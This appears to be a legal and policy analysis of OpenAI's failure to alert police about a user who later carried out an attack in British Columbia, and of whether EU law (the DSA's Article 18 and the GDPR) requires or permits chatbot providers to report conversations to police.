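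Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient", and on 21 September the province sued OpenAI in California. It argues that a single call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Several victims and families have sued too. The province's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

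An independent regulator is a much weaker safeguard if it can't see the records promptly, and British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had trouble getting information from OpenAI. The office asked the company in February about its policies and the attacker's interactions with its applications, opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce documents. By the end of October, OpenAI had gone to court to challenge the order.

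The case is weak evidence for keeping conversations longer. OpenAI had the text, its software found the account and people reviewed the account. The failures came later, in OpenAI's decision not to report to the police and in its system for recognising users who return. The province's claim about a single call is hard to assess because the outcome would have depended on what the police did with a report made eight months before the attack.

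### Whether European law requires a report

If the same thing had happened in the EU, the closest rule would have been Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to hosting services. When a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. The duty covers crimes that are "likely to take place" and does not require an imminent attack or a named target, so its threshold is lower than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025.

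It is unclear whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The Digital Services Act (DSA) defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A saved chat history partly fits, because the user supplies the prompts and wants the service to keep them. But the model writes the answers, and the provider keeps safety copies of temporary or deleted chats on its own initiative. The duty would apply more clearly to conversations that users publish through a shared link.

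The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announces that ChatGPT was designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the resulting duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. The designation therefore does not settle whether ChatGPT counts as a host for every conversation.

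Even for ordinary hosts, Article 18 "remains open for interpretation" on which crimes count and what information a provider must hand over, according to the Commission's own consultation paper, reproduced in BSA's *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA*. The consultation closed in January 2026, and the European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026) followed in March. Practical arrangements for reporting are further along. Germany's federal police, for example, have a reporting portal, described in Bundeskriminalamt's *Submission of notices to the BKA*.

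Another difficulty is deciding when a company "becomes aware". If reviewers have read a conversation and discussed calling the police, it is hard to argue that the company is unaware. A classifier's score that nobody has looked at is probably not enough. This gives companies a bad incentive to review fewer flags, since they would then have fewer duties.

Article 18 of the DSA does not require a host to search for threats or to store conversations in case one appears. The DSA also rules out general monitoring obligations and, according to its preamble, provides no legal basis for profiling users to find possible crimes. National law may still require a report. In Germany, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder in time to prevent it commits an offence by failing to report it, although applying this to a reviewer in another country would raise further questions.

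### What a provider may report

Even if no law requires a report, the GDPR can permit one. Its preamble treats reporting a possible crime or threat to public security in an individual case as a company's legitimate interest. This is consistent with *Meta*, which concerned law enforcement as a general aim. Vital interests can also be a legal basis for a report when a particular person's life is in danger.

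Health information is harder to report. Article 9 of the GDPR allows a provider to use it to protect someone's life only if the person it concerns is physically or legally unable to consent. Someone planning an attack can usually consent but won't, so the provider would need another of the article's exceptions. It could reduce the problem by reporting the threat and the account details and leaving out months of conversation about depression.

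The threshold for reporting users to the police affects who bears the risk. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and five of the users will later attack someone. A strict rule leads to 100 reports, one of them about a future attacker. A looser rule leads to 1,000 reports, three of them about future attackers. Under the looser rule, the police get a chance to stop two more attacks, but they also receive reports about 898 more people who would never have attacked anyone.

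Whether reporting a user to the police is proportionate depends partly on how the police respond. A careful conversation or the temporary removal of a gun, as in *Kotilainen*, is much easier to justify than an armed raid. The provider can't control that response, but it can explain how uncertain it is and record its reasons for reporting. It can also tell the user about the report once doing so no longer endangers anyone.

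European law would very likely forbid a provider to forward every automated flag to the police. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice required people to check each match before passing it on, and a report based on a private conversation can do at least as much harm as such a match. OpenAI reserves "sole discretion" to share data over any violation of its terms, which goes well beyond what balancing would allow. For instance, a breach of the rules on spam would not justify giving the police someone's conversations.

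When the police request a conversation, *Prokuratuur* suggests that a court or independent body should approve the request first, since a conversation can reveal at least as much as telephone records. When a provider reports a conversation voluntarily, nobody outside the company checks the disclosure first. That is acceptable in an emergency, but it bypasses the courts if officials regularly encourage a provider to send material that the officials would otherwise need permission to obtain.
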